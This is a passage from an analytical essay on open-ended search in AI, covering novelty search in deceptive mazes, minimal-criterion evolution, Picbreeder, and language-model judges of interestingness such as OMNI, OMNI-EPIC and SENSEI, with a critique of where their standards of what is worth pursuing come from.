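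Their hard maze is deceptive by design. Dead ends run towards the exit and stop just short of it, while the route that works first leads away. The ordinary fitness function is

$$f = b - d,$$

where $d$ is the robot's distance from the exit when its time runs out and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot jammed at the end of a dead end, with one wall between it and the exit, outscores a robot that has set off along the correct route. Evolution therefore breeds from the jammed one.

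A small neural network controls each robot's turning and speed. It receives six readings of the distance to the nearest obstacle and four signals that indicate roughly where the exit lies, but no map. The networks evolve through an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations.

### The algorithm

Novelty search leaves NEAT alone and replaces the fitness function. Each new controller goes through the same steps:

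1. The program runs the controller in the maze for a fixed time.
2. It records the controller's behaviour descriptor, the list of measurements by which two behaviours are compared. In the main experiment this was simply the point where the robot ended up.
3. It finds the $k$ nearest descriptors among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and averages the distances to them.
4. Controllers with high averages reproduce, with mutations.
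5. If a controller's average exceeds a threshold, its descriptor goes into the archive.

The average in the third step is the novelty score. For a behaviour $x$ with nearest neighbours $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

A robot scores higher when fewer others have stopped near its final position. The scoring formula doesn't include the exit. The program separately checks whether any robot has finished within five units of the exit, but only to decide when to end the run.

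Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on the hard maze and on an easier one, with a limit of 250,000 evaluations. As a control, they gave the robots random scores.

| Basis for selection | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

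On the hard maze, rewarding robots for approaching the exit worked no better than rewarding them at random. Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, and those selected for novelty made it walk significantly further than those selected for walking.

The controllers account for part of novelty search's success. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the mazes with a different kind of network, simpler sensors and a plainer method of mutation. Novelty search solved their hard map in 23 of 50 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit solved it in none. Novelty search still did better, but it should not be expected to succeed in nearly 100 per cent of runs in general.

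### What counts as a difference

Suppose three robots have ended their runs at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and two new ones, P and Q, end at (1,1) and (5,5). Take $k = 2$ and straight-line distance. P's two nearest neighbours among the first three are each 1 unit away, so P scores 1. Q's are each $\sqrt{41}$ units away, so Q scores about 6.4 and is far more likely to reproduce.

We can also describe the same five runs by how often each robot touched a wall. The earlier robots made 3, 4 and 5 contacts, P made 9 and Q made 4. P's two nearest neighbours are 4 and 5 contacts away, an average of 4.5. Q matches one earlier robot and differs from the next nearest by 1, an average of 0.5.

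| Robot | End point | Novelty by end point | Wall contacts | Novelty by wall contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1,1) | 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Q | (5,5) | 6.4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The ranking has reversed although the robots did exactly the same things. Even if the descriptor includes both coordinates and the wall contacts, the ranking depends on the unit of length. Q wins by about 6.4 to 4.6 in the original unit, but if the experimenter switches to a unit ten times as long, so that Q's end point becomes (0.5, 0.5), P wins by 4.5 to 0.9. Someone has to decide how many bumps against a wall should count as much as a metre of travel, and the idea of novelty doesn't determine the answer.

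So the choice of descriptor involves a judgement about which differences are worth having. Lehman and Stanley used the end point because "what is important is reaching a certain location", and they advise fitting the measure of novelty to the problem, as one would fit a fitness function. The score doesn't include the exit, but the experimenters chose the descriptor knowing that the task was to get somewhere. The robots also had those four sensors pointing at the exit. Novelty search needed less guidance than the fitness function did because nobody had to know the route, but the experimenters still had to know what kind of thing a solution would be.

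Lehman and Stanley tested how sensitive the method is to this choice by trying several other descriptors on the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during the run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference, even though the space of possible behaviours then had 400 dimensions. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid and treating all end points in the same square as identical did little harm until the grid was down to four squares by four, when solutions took about three times as long. Using the fitness score itself as the descriptor did much more harm. It treats robots at equal distances from the exit as the same, even if they are on opposite sides of the maze, and with it novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

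Judging by these results, a descriptor can be much too detailed or much too crude and still work. But every descriptor tested was built from the robot's position, which was the relevant thing to measure. A descriptor that left position out, such as a count of wall contacts, would have been a harder test.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, consider this a serious problem. They argue that because a person chooses the descriptor, the exploration, the diversity and the final performance all depend on that person's beliefs, and one can hardly tell what the algorithm contributed. They describe more general alternatives from other researchers. One uses the contents of the computer's memory as the descriptor. Another lists the actions each agent would take in a fixed set of situations, which requires no knowledge of the task. Raisbeck and colleagues admit that even with the second,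 someone must choose the situations and how much weight to give each. Including every situation doesn't solve this, since two agents might then count as different because of a situation that neither will ever meet.

### Learning the measure of novelty

Later work uses machine learning for parts of this job. *BR-NS* (2021) replaces the archive and the nearest-neighbour search with a learned mechanism for estimating novelty, inspired by curiosity methods, particularly those of Burda and colleagues. This changes how the program determines whether a behaviour is familiar, but doesn't specify which measurements make up the behaviour.

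Other researchers have had a neural network learn the descriptor too. They usually use an autoencoder, which compresses a recording of what happened, such as a camera image, into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the recording from them. Those numbers serve as the descriptor, so nobody has to decide in advance that position matters or that wall contacts don't. But the autoencoder keeps whatever helps most in rebuilding the recording, so a shadow that sweeps across half the image may take up more of the descriptor than a small object the robot has picked up. The designer still chooses the recording and the standard for a good reconstruction, and neither choice is based on which outcomes are worthwhile.

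Novelty search can have a problem similar to that of the noisy television. If it describes each robot by its end point, it would ignore a television in the maze, since changing the channel does not move the robot. It would lose that protection if it compared raw screens instead. Herel and colleagues propose something close to this for Atari games, where the program cannot easily locate the player. They reward an agent for being the first in its generation to produce a given screen. An agent able to switch channels at random could presumably collect that reward indefinitely.

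### Covering the space, and getting lost in it

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, and they found their model consistent with a classical novelty search experiment. This would explain how it can find the exit without any information about where the exit is, since an even spread of end points across an enclosed maze has to include it. Such a spread is hard to produce because nobody can sample the behaviour space directly. An experimenter can pick a network's connections at random but cannot pick where the resulting robot will end up, and many random networks will do much the same thing, such as driving into the nearest wall.

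The archive helps with this. The common explanation is that it stops the search from returning to behaviours it has already explored. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* disputes this. It argues from simple worked cases that the archive can enable backtracking, which is often desirable, and that a key effect of the archive is to correct biases caused by poor measures of distance between behaviours. Lehman and Stanley found that the archive could be small. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs with an archive limited to 250 entries, in which new entries replaced the oldest.

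Covering a space evenly is much less useful when most of it is worthless. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty ground, and ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved the maze five times and selection for closeness to the exit solved it twice, which was not a significant difference. A robot inside the maze must learn to turn corners to reach anywhere new, while one outside only has to head off at a slightly different angle. If the open ground covered 99 times the area of the maze, a perfectly even spread would put one end point in a hundred inside the maze. Woolley and Stanley (2013) generalise from experience of this kind in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, writing that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

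This makes the method an awkward substitute for knowing what matters. It eventually runs out of new places to go in a closed space, but it can keep finding trivial ones forever in an open space. The maze's walls provided much of the guidance that an objective would have given the robot, much as the designers of video games helped curious agents to score.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports that novelty search keeps producing evolvable individuals long after the population has reached the boundaries of its behaviour space. An individual is evolvable if its mutated offspring spread widely and evenly across that space. The paper suggests that this happens because what counts as novel keeps changing. A rare place becomes common once robots gather there, which would favour lineages that can quickly produce something else. Such a population may be well prepared for a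 new task, though someone still has to supply the task.

### A test that everyone must pass

One fix is to add a minimal criterion, a viability test that a candidate must pass to be considered for reproduction. In the opened maze, for example, the robot might have to stay inside. The program then selects by novelty among the candidates that pass, as before. This excludes worthless regions from the search but doesn't direct it within the remaining space.

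Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, studied the criterion without any reward for novelty. The creatures in their simulated world, Chromaria, are small coloured images controlled by neural networks. A creature has to move away from its birthplace and plant itself on ground whose colours resemble its own. It reproduces if the match is close enough, and otherwise the program removes it. At first only the colourful border offers suitable ground, but planted creatures stay where they are and become part of the scenery, so each success can open up places for creatures that could not have planted themselves before.

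The researchers set the required match at 75, 87.5 or 95 per cent, and in a control condition they let every creature reproduce whatever it did. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. The population stagnated when the test was extremely strict and when there was no test, but kept diversifying in an orderly way at settings in between. This evidence comes from one unusual world, and partly from looking at pictures of it, but it suggests that a test unrelated to quality can keep a population both varied and coherent if someone sets the difficulty correctly.

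*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) extends the idea by evolving mazes alongside the robots that navigate them. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and of routes through them. The method needed neither a behaviour descriptor nor an archive, which makes it the most direct answer to Raisbeck and colleagues' complaint. Its designers still judged what was worth having when they set the criterion and chose to evolve mazes.

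A minimal criterion looks more like a stake than anything in novelty search itself. Candidates that fail it leave no descendants, and Soros and colleagues describe life on Earth as having such a criterion too, which is to survive long enough to reproduce. A Chromarian behaves a little like the bacterium that swims towards sugar, since it uses the colours under and ahead of its body to find a place where it can succeed.

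But the resemblance fails at the point that matters to enactivists, because sugar keeps the bacterium going, whereas planting on matching ground does nothing to maintain a Chromarian. A Chromarian that plants successfully is frozen in place for good, so success ends its activity just as failure does. Only its lineage continues, because the experimenter's program copies successful creatures. The experimenter could instead have required planting on ground of contrasting colours without changing what the creature is. Froese and Ziemke's robot, switched off for crossing a line on a table, was in the same position. A minimal criterion amounts to a stake only when meeting it is largely the same activity as keeping oneself in existence, as it is for an organism.

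Lehman and Stanley draw on biologists, among them Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that natural selection is the main force behind increasing complexity. On this view, which Lehman and Stanley acknowledge is controversial, the struggle to survive mostly narrows what evolution can try, and complexity accumulates where selection is loose enough to permit it. If that is right, mortality explains why organisms have standards at all but contributes much less to the variety of living things, which complicates the idea that inventiveness comes from having a life to lose. This view fits the stagnation in Chromaria under the strictest test, but it fits less well with the stagnation when there was no test at all.

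### Stepping stones and the picture of a skull

The other fix is to let people choose. Picbreeder was a website where visitors evolved pictures. The program showed 15 images, the visitor picked the appealing ones, and the program bred the next 15 from those. Visitors could publish their results for others to evolve further. Nobody had an overall aim, but the community produced recognisable pictures, including a butterfly after 90 generations and a skull after 74.

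Woolley and Stanley then ran the same evolutionary algorithm with the skull as its objective, using a fitness function that rewarded resemblance to the finished picture. All twenty attempts, each 30,000 generations long, failed to reproduce it. In slides for a 2014 workshop, Stanley argues that "a better image-matcher would be worse". The skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, so a program that measures resemblance more accurately discards them more reliably. Visitors had kept those ancestors because they found them interesting for other reasons.

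This is the basis of a general argument against objectives. Rewarding progress towards a distant goal requires knowing which intermediate steps lead there. People often know this for modest goals, but for ambitious ones they don't, so they reward resemblance to the goal, which the steps may lack. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to create it. Someone who had tried to produce it by rewarding whatever sounded most like it would have had no reason to favour the music that led to it.

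Without knowing which stepping stones lead to the goal, a search can reward novelty instead. Novelty can't identify the right stepping stones either, but a search that rewards it doesn't discard them for failing to resemble the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search is not blind enumeration. A two-legged robot has only so many simple ways to fall over. Once the archive contains them, the robot has to stay up for a moment to do something new, and eventually it can only end up somewhere new by walking. Because NEAT starts with small networks, the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones.

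The argument against resemblance as a guide is strong, and the hard maze supports it directly. The skull is weaker evidence than it appears from the generation counts. Picbreeder's visitors could have ended up with any of a vast number of pleasing pictures, and the researchers chose the skull as a target only after somebody had found it, whereas the automated runs had to reach that one picture. The 74 generations it took to reach a good picture are therefore not directly comparable to the 30,000 that failed to produce a specific one. Looking back along successful lineages also introduces a bias, because every successful picture has stepping stones behind it, while the many odd pictures that led nowhere are left out.

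People, not a novelty measure, chose the pictures in Picbreeder, and they drew on a lifetime of looking at faces and animals. As Woolley and Stanley note, people recognise the importance of symmetry and connect new shapes with things in the world. Visitors had no example showing which blob would lead to a skull, but they could use their experience to recognise when a blob had begun to look like something. The case for abandoning objectives therefore doesn't establish that novelty can replace judgement.

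Woolley and Stanley later combined the two. Their program showed a user 12 robot behaviours in the maze. The user selected promising ones and chose whether to breed from them directly, start a short novelty search from them, or optimise them for closeness to the exit. Six people who were familiar with evolutionary algorithms, but were not the researchers themselves, each solved the hard maze five times.

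| Method | Average evaluations to solve the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 7,481 |
| Reward for passing waypoints on the correct route | 26,954 |
| Novelty search alone | 33,320 |

The users made about 32 choices per solution, more than half of them requests for novelty, and took under seven minutes on average. Being able to see the whole maze may explain some of their advantage, but probably not all of it, because in the waypoint condition a fitness function that encoded the correct route still needed more than three times as many evaluations. Woolley and Stanley think people noticed subtler behavior that would be hard to put into a formula, such as a robot doubling back before rejoining the right path. But the users knew what mazes are and that the robots were supposed to get out of this one, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people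 choose when nobody knows what success would look like.

Human selection is also slow and tiring. Users typically stop a session of interactive evolution after only 10 to 20 generations, which is one reason later researchers tried replacing the user with a language model.

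## Asking a language model what is interesting: OMNI

Unlike Picbreeder's visitors, a language model doesn't get tired of choosing, and it has learned from a lot of text in which people describe what excites or bores them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), which uses a language model to choose what a reinforcement learning agent should practise.

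### Why not a formula?

OMNI's designers include Lehman and Stanley, who had introduced novelty search. By 2023 they and their co-authors had concluded that every hand-written formula for interestingness fails once a program optimises it. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Novelty and learning progress both reward trivial variations, so an agent following learning progress could lay out silverware in slightly new arrangements forever.

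A person sees at once that the silverware is a waste of time but would struggle to state the rule behind that judgement. Zhang and colleagues compare this to Justice Potter Stewart's remark in a 1964 Supreme Court case, "I know it when I see it". They propose consulting a language model trained on the writing of people who could make such judgements, instead of trying to write down the rule.

The OMNI paper expects Goodhart's law to apply to a language model that judges what is interesting. If someone trained a program to generate tasks that the model rates as interesting, the ratings would eventually become a poor measure of interestingness. OMNI is partly protected because its agent earns reward for completing tasks, not for getting high ratings from the model. For the longer run, the paper suggests correcting the model with new human ratings.

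### How OMNI picks a task

OMNI combines the judge with learning progress, which it uses to choose tasks and not as the agent's reward. Every so often the program tests the agent on all the tasks and corrects each success rate $t$ for luck, using the rate $t_{\text{rand}}$ that an agent pressing buttons at random achieves:

$$t_{\text{norm}} = \frac{t - t_{\text{rand}}}{1 - t_{\text{rand}}}.$$

It then keeps two running averages of the corrected rate, one that responds quickly to change and one that lags behind it. When the agent is improving, the quick average $p_{\text{recent}}$ runs ahead of the slow one $p_{\text{gradual}}$, and the gap measures its progress:

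$$LP = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|, \qquad f(p) = \frac{0.9\,p}{p + 0.1(1-2p)}.$$

The function $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap between 10 and 20 per cent counts as about 0.19, while one between 80 and 90 per cent counts as about 0.015. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly and comes up for practice again.

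The program then uses the language model to sort tasks into interesting and boring. It labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and asks the model which of the remaining tasks would be boring for an agent that can already do that one. It sets those aside, takes the remaining task with the highest success rate, and repeats until every task is sorted. For example, if the agent is best at "collect wood", that task counts as interesting by default. The model should then label "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring, and the next interesting task might be "place table". The program therefore asks the model only whether a task would add anything to the list of interesting tasks, which is a narrower question than whether the task is worth doing.

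Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose only three tasks remain, and weights are proportional to learning progress.

| Task | Learning progress | Share before judging | Multiplier | Share after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "collect 7 wood" | 0.30 | 67% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| "make stone pickaxe" | 0.10 | 22% | 1 | 66.5% |
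| "place furnace" | 0.05 | 11% | 1 | 33.3% |

The agent was improving three times as fast at the wood task as at the pickaxe task, but it will now attempt the wood task only about once in 500 tries. The real program also passes learning progress through an S-shaped curve that narrows the gaps between tasks. This makes it even harder for rapid progress to outweigh a "boring" label, so the label effectively rules a task out.

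### Three test worlds

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats of those 15, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, which the program always recorded as failed. Their second world, BabyAI, is a grid of small rooms with 1,364 possible tasks, each a chain of up to five instructions, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball.

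The third simulated world is a kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposes three new tasks at a time, based on what the agent can and cannot do. It also writes the conditions for success, which a program checks. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick anything up, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

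The researchers ran each method ten times in each world. They counted a task as learned when its success rate reached 20 per cent in the first two worlds and 60 per cent in the kitchen. The table gives medians.

| Tasks learned | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
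| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent also learned more of Crafter's boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, although it hardly practised them. Presumably an agent that can collect one piece of wood has little more to learn to collect seven. This result is the paper's best evidence that the language model's judgements steered the agent towards something useful and not just towards variety.

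The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two comparison methods drew their tasks from random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink while the bread lies sliced, and most were too difficult for the agent. GPT-4 was told to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, and it suggested picking up a knife. OMNI's lead therefore shows that GPT-4 could propose feasible tasks, but is much weaker evidence that those tasks were interesting. In BabyAI, all the agents performed poorly, and OMNI's average success rate over the full set of tasks was 0.75 per cent.

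### Whose labels?

Zhang and colleagues also built an "oracle" version of OMNI, in which their own labels replace the language model. In Crafter, the oracle gives full weight to the 15 tasks they chose and a weight of 0.001 to the rest. OMNI did almost exactly as well as the oracle, which shows that GPT-3's judgments agreed with their labels. They conclude that language models can capture key aspects of what humans typically find interesting, but they didn't ask a wider group of people which tasks they found interesting.

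The prompts also helped GPT-3 agree. The Crafter prompt contains three worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the example marks collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting and all tasks involving other materials as interesting. GPT-3 only had to continue the pattern. The BabyAI prompt also states explicitly that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. Only the kitchen prompt contains no examples.

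In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the language model with a program that converts task descriptions into numbers, groups similar ones together, and treats a task as boring if it falls into the same group as one already on the list. This program did as well as OMNI in the main Crafter test, where the only boring tasks were repeats, so that test did not require a language model. When the researchers added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", OMNI did significantly better. An agent that has mastered both halves of a compound task has little left to learn from it, but the program could not reliably detect this from similarity of wording.

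In the original Crafter, the player must eat, drink, sleep and fight off monsters. The researchers removed these survival demands, along with the seven of the game's 22 tasks that concern them, because an agent might fail to make a pickaxe merely through bad luck with a monster. They later ran a shorter test on the unmodified game, with three runs per method, and OMNI still came out ahead, so removing survival doesn't explain its success. But in the main experiment, the agent learned what to pursue in a world where its character had no needs.

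### OMNI-EPIC and the expanding archive

OMNI could choose tasks only within worlds that people had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended it with language models that write the worlds as well. (EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".) The program keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, and it starts from three descriptions supplied by the researchers. It then repeats a cycle:

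1. It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and shows them to a language model, which describes a new task in words.
2. A language model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator, including the reward and a separate test of success. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error messages and up to five chances to repair it.
3. An interestingness model compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing.
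4. An agent controlling a small simulated robot trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar one.
5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the program revises the task a limited number of times and then archives it as a failure.

The model that invents a task is given only a small part of the archive, so it can repeat a task from the rest of it. The check in the third step is meant to catch these repeats. Faldor and colleagues compare the process to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

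They ran 200 cycles without training any agents, treating every task as solved, to see how varied the tasks would become. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, but the program later generated tasks with moving platforms, levers, a football match between two robots, and a building site where the robot sorts debris while avoiding a bulldozer. In a shorter run with real training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the interestingness model rejected 1.

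Rejecting one task in 23 filters out very little, and some of the tasks that passed look repetitive. In two consecutive tasks from that run, the robot has to push a two-metre cube weighing five kilograms into a circle three metres in radius, on a flat square 50 metres across. The tasks differ mainly in where the robot starts and whether the episode ends when the cube reaches the circle. The program may have written the second task as a revision of the first, which its rules allow, but a person asked for interestingly different challenges would be unlikely to offer both.

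Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had completed its task. The participants' judgements agreed with the automatic success test 72.7 per cent of the time. The study checked the success test, not the choice of tasks. It also suggests caution about the count of 16, since people disagreed with more than a quarter of the test's verdicts.

Another weakness is that OMNI-EPIC's main measure of progress is partly circular. It counts the tasks that were suitably difficult, that an agent eventually solved and that a language model considers interesting compared with earlier ones. OMNI-EPIC scored higher than a version without an interestingness model, but a system that uses a language model to select interesting tasks should do well when a language model is also used to evaluate them. A second measure avoids this circularity. The researchers mapped the descriptions and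 code of all the tasks onto a plane, divided it into cells and counted how many cells each version reached. The full system reached significantly more cells than versions without the archive or the interestingness model, although the researchers ran each version only three times. As with novelty search, greater variety doesn't show that the tasks were worthwhile.

### Interest without words

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC both need tasks that can be described in words. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent that works from camera images and basic movements, as a robot would. They describe a robot at a desk, which could try hitting the desk at various speeds, whereas a person would immediately open the drawer. The robot faces what they call a chicken-or-egg problem, because it can't know that opening a drawer is interesting until it has opened one.

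Their solution consults a judge before the main exploration begins. A first agent explores by seeking out situations where several predictors disagree. GPT-4 then looks at pairs of images from that run and picks the more interesting of each pair, or neither. From these choices a neural network learns to give any image an interest score, $r^{\text{sem}}$. A second agent explores with the reward

$$r = r^{\text{sem}} + \beta\, r^{\text{dis}},$$

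where $r^{\text{dis}}$ measures the disagreement among its own predictors. The weight $\beta$ is small while the interest score is low by the agent's recent standards, and becomes larger when the score is high. In a dungeon game, this draws the agent first towards a key and then, once it is there, towards actions whose results it can't yet predict, such as picking the key up.

Sancaktar and colleagues report that the scores peaked at moments such as opening a drawer or picking up a key, and that the method led to more interaction with objects. But the network gives the sight of a key the same score however many keys the agent has collected, and only the disagreement term fades. In OMNI, a task can become boring as the agent masters others.

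Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, make this point in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a wider survey of supposedly curious language-model agents. They argue that most such agents only produce varied output from a fixed model. To count as curious, an agent would have to predict how its environment responds, improve those predictions as it goes, act where it expects them to improve most, and retain what it learned. They consider SENSEI a promising design by these criteria, along with WorldLLM, a 2025 system in which a language model writes hypotheses about an environment and revises them as results come in. They add that open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to decide for itself what to investigate, which none of the systems they discuss fully does. People specified the space of hypotheses for WorldLLM, and SENSEI's criterion for what is interesting was fixed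 before the agent began acting.

### The argument from borrowing

All these judges take their standard from people, and this suggests a general argument against relying on them for anything truly new:

1. An interestingness model gets its standard of what is worth pursuing from human text, images and ratings.
2. Those sources record what people have already found interesting or dull.
3. Where human precedent runs out, they therefore contain no verdict for the model to repeat.
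4. So in such cases the model will either fail or merely extrapolate from old verdicts.

The first premise holds only if the model has absorbed the human standard accurately, which experiments comparing models with people could test. The experiments with OMNI and its successors hardly test the conclusion, because they use settings that people have written a great deal about, such as Minecraft and kitchens. Many of OMNI-EPIC's inventions, such as jumping between platforms over lava or leaping over rolling logs, are common in video games. Faldor and colleagues searched online for their environments and didn't find them, but they say they "cannot rule out" that the program was reproducing something similar to its training data. They also leave open whether it would generalise beyond human data.

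#### An old standard can fit a new case

Someone who has learned that a joke is dull the second time can apply this to a joke that nobody has told before. Similarly, a model can detect that a task repeats another without needing text about that particular task. Extrapolating isn't failing, so the argument depends largely on the word "merely" in its conclusion. Whether the extrapolation is sound depends on whether the conditions that made the old standard a good one still hold.

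Zhang and colleagues found a case where GPT-3's judgments of what was interesting didn't suit the agent. They added tasks to Crafter that differed from the originals only in wording, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 labelled them boring, as they would have been for a person. But the agent knew no English and received each task as a set of arbitrary word codes, so it had to discover that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. In this version, OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone, while the oracle's agent learned 389. When the researchers told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent perceived synonyms as completely different tasks, its labels changed and the agent learned 393.

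The failure was hard to spot because the question looked ordinary. Almost everyone who writes about what is worth learning assumes the reader knows what "gather" means, so there was little precedent for a learner that doesn't. The researchers traced the problem by comparing OMNI with an oracle built from their own labels, but such labels won't be available in a field where nobody knows what is worth doing. Showing the model the agent's success rates may help. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their judgments when shown these rates, which differed between synonyms, even though nobody had explained the problem.

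A more direct test of the argument would be to train a model only on text written before some date and ask it which ideas emerging at the time deserved pursuit. If it picked ideas that later proved fruitful more often than people at the time did, the case for extrapolation would be much stronger. If it picked whatever resembled past successes, it would have the same flaw as the program that tried to breed a skull by rewarding resemblance to one.

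#### People borrow too

Human beings also borrow their standards, from evolution and from their elders. Sancaktar and colleagues cite the psychologist Karl Groos, who thought that children have a strong drive to watch what adults do and work it into their play. The researchers see language models as a similar way to pass culture on to machines. Children who borrowed their standards have grown up to do unprecedented things, so a borrowed standard can be useful beyond precedent.

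This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that borrowing a standard is itself the defect. But it doesn't show that a model's borrowed standard will work as well as a child's, because a child's standard changes. A child who takes up an admired hobby and finds it tedious will probably drop it, and may end up with tastes that the adults don't share. OMNI's judge responds to the agent's growing list of skills, but its idea of what makes an addition worthwhile stays the same throughout training. Zhang and colleagues propose updating the judge with human feedback, but that correction would come from the same source as the original standard.

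#### Learning progress isn't borrowed

OMNI already contains a signal that doesn't depend on human precedent. No text records how quickly a particular agent is improving at making iron swords, so the program has to test the agent to find out. Amayuelas and colleagues insist on a similar distinction between what a model brings from its training and what it learns from its current environment, because prior knowledge is easily mistaken for new learning.

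In OMNI, however, the signal that isn't borrowed has less influence than the language model's judgment. It measures progress on tasks that people or language models have named, and that judgment can outweigh it by a factor of a thousand. Zhang and colleagues could give the signal more influence by regularly including the agent's results in the language model's prompt, as they did in the trials with synonyms. Even then, the results would mainly reveal errors about what the agent could learn, and wouldn't reveal that the model had selected the wrong things for it to learn.

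AutoDiscovery, another system that Amayuelas and colleagues discuss, draws more on evidence from the world. It has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, runs an experiment on real data, has the model rate the hypothesis again, and rewards the search for large changes in the rating. The experimental results don't come from human writing, but the initial rating and the idea of which hypotheses are worth stating still do.

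#### The enactive rejoinder

An enactivist can accept all three replies and still see a difference between a bacterium and a language model. The bacterium inherits its attraction to sugar, just as the model inherits its view of numerical repeats. But if the bacterium's surroundings change and the compound it swims towards no longer feeds it, it dies, and any relatives with a different preference take over. Survival therefore tests the inherited preference even in conditions that no ancestor met, and nobody has to notice the mistake or have the correct labels.

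Nothing comparable happens to OMNI's judge. If it rejects a task that would have led to further skills, the agent learns fewer skills and the judge stays the same. Zhang and colleagues stored the model's answers and reused them across runs to save money, so the same judgment could guide later agents regardless of what happened to the first. Adding survival to the reward doesn't help either. In OMNI-EPIC's code for one of the cube-pushing tasks, a term called "survival" equals 1 at every step. Only its name connects it to staying alive, as with the robot inputs that stood for hunger and thirst.

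Having needs would also change what counts as worth doing. In Crafter, OMNI treats "collect 2 drink" as boring for an agent that can already collect one, which makes sense if the goal is to learn many skills. But an animal has to keep drinking, and its thousandth drink matters to it as much as its first. People who write about what is interesting seldom mention such needs, because they can take water for granted. A standard of interestingness based on their writing may therefore leave out much of what matters most to a living creature.

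This rejoinder is stronger on where a standard comes from than on how well it selects. Survival removes standards that kill their owners or leave them without descendants, and passes nearly everything else, so it can hardly explain why people came to prefer one piece of music or one theorem to another. Failure in those fields is rarely fatal, and much of the correction comes from other people and from ideas that don't work out. An engineer could do something similar for a machine by recording which tasks later turned out to be stepping stones and retraining the judge on that record. Results would then correct the judge even though it had nothing to lose, but someone would still have to decide which results to count.

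## Whether language models choose the goals people choose

OMNI rests on the assumption that language models share people's sense of what is interesting, which Zhang and colleagues checked only against their own labels. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a game in which 175 people had chosen their own goals.

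### Six potions and a surprise test

The game comes from an earlier study of people by Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*. The player is an alchemist who can try to make any of six potions and has to find each recipe, a fixed sequence of two or four ingredients, by trial and error. An attempt can use each of the four available ingredients only once, so a two-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24. After each attempt, the flask either fills or stays empty.

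Some of the recipes share parts, though nobody tells the players which. One four-ingredient potion needs the recipes for the two simplest potions, A and B, in that order, and one two-ingredient potion needs finished flasks of A and B. A player who notices this can skip most of the search. The other two potions have no such shortcut.

Players practise each potion twice and then get 144 attempts, choosing a potion each time. They then take a surprise test, in which they have to make every potion four times without feedback. The test also includes two new potions, whose recipes are the two halves of a four-ingredient recipe from the main game. The participants were university students and got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes. A player who only wanted to see flasks fill could find one recipe and repeat it 144 times, but would do badly in the test.

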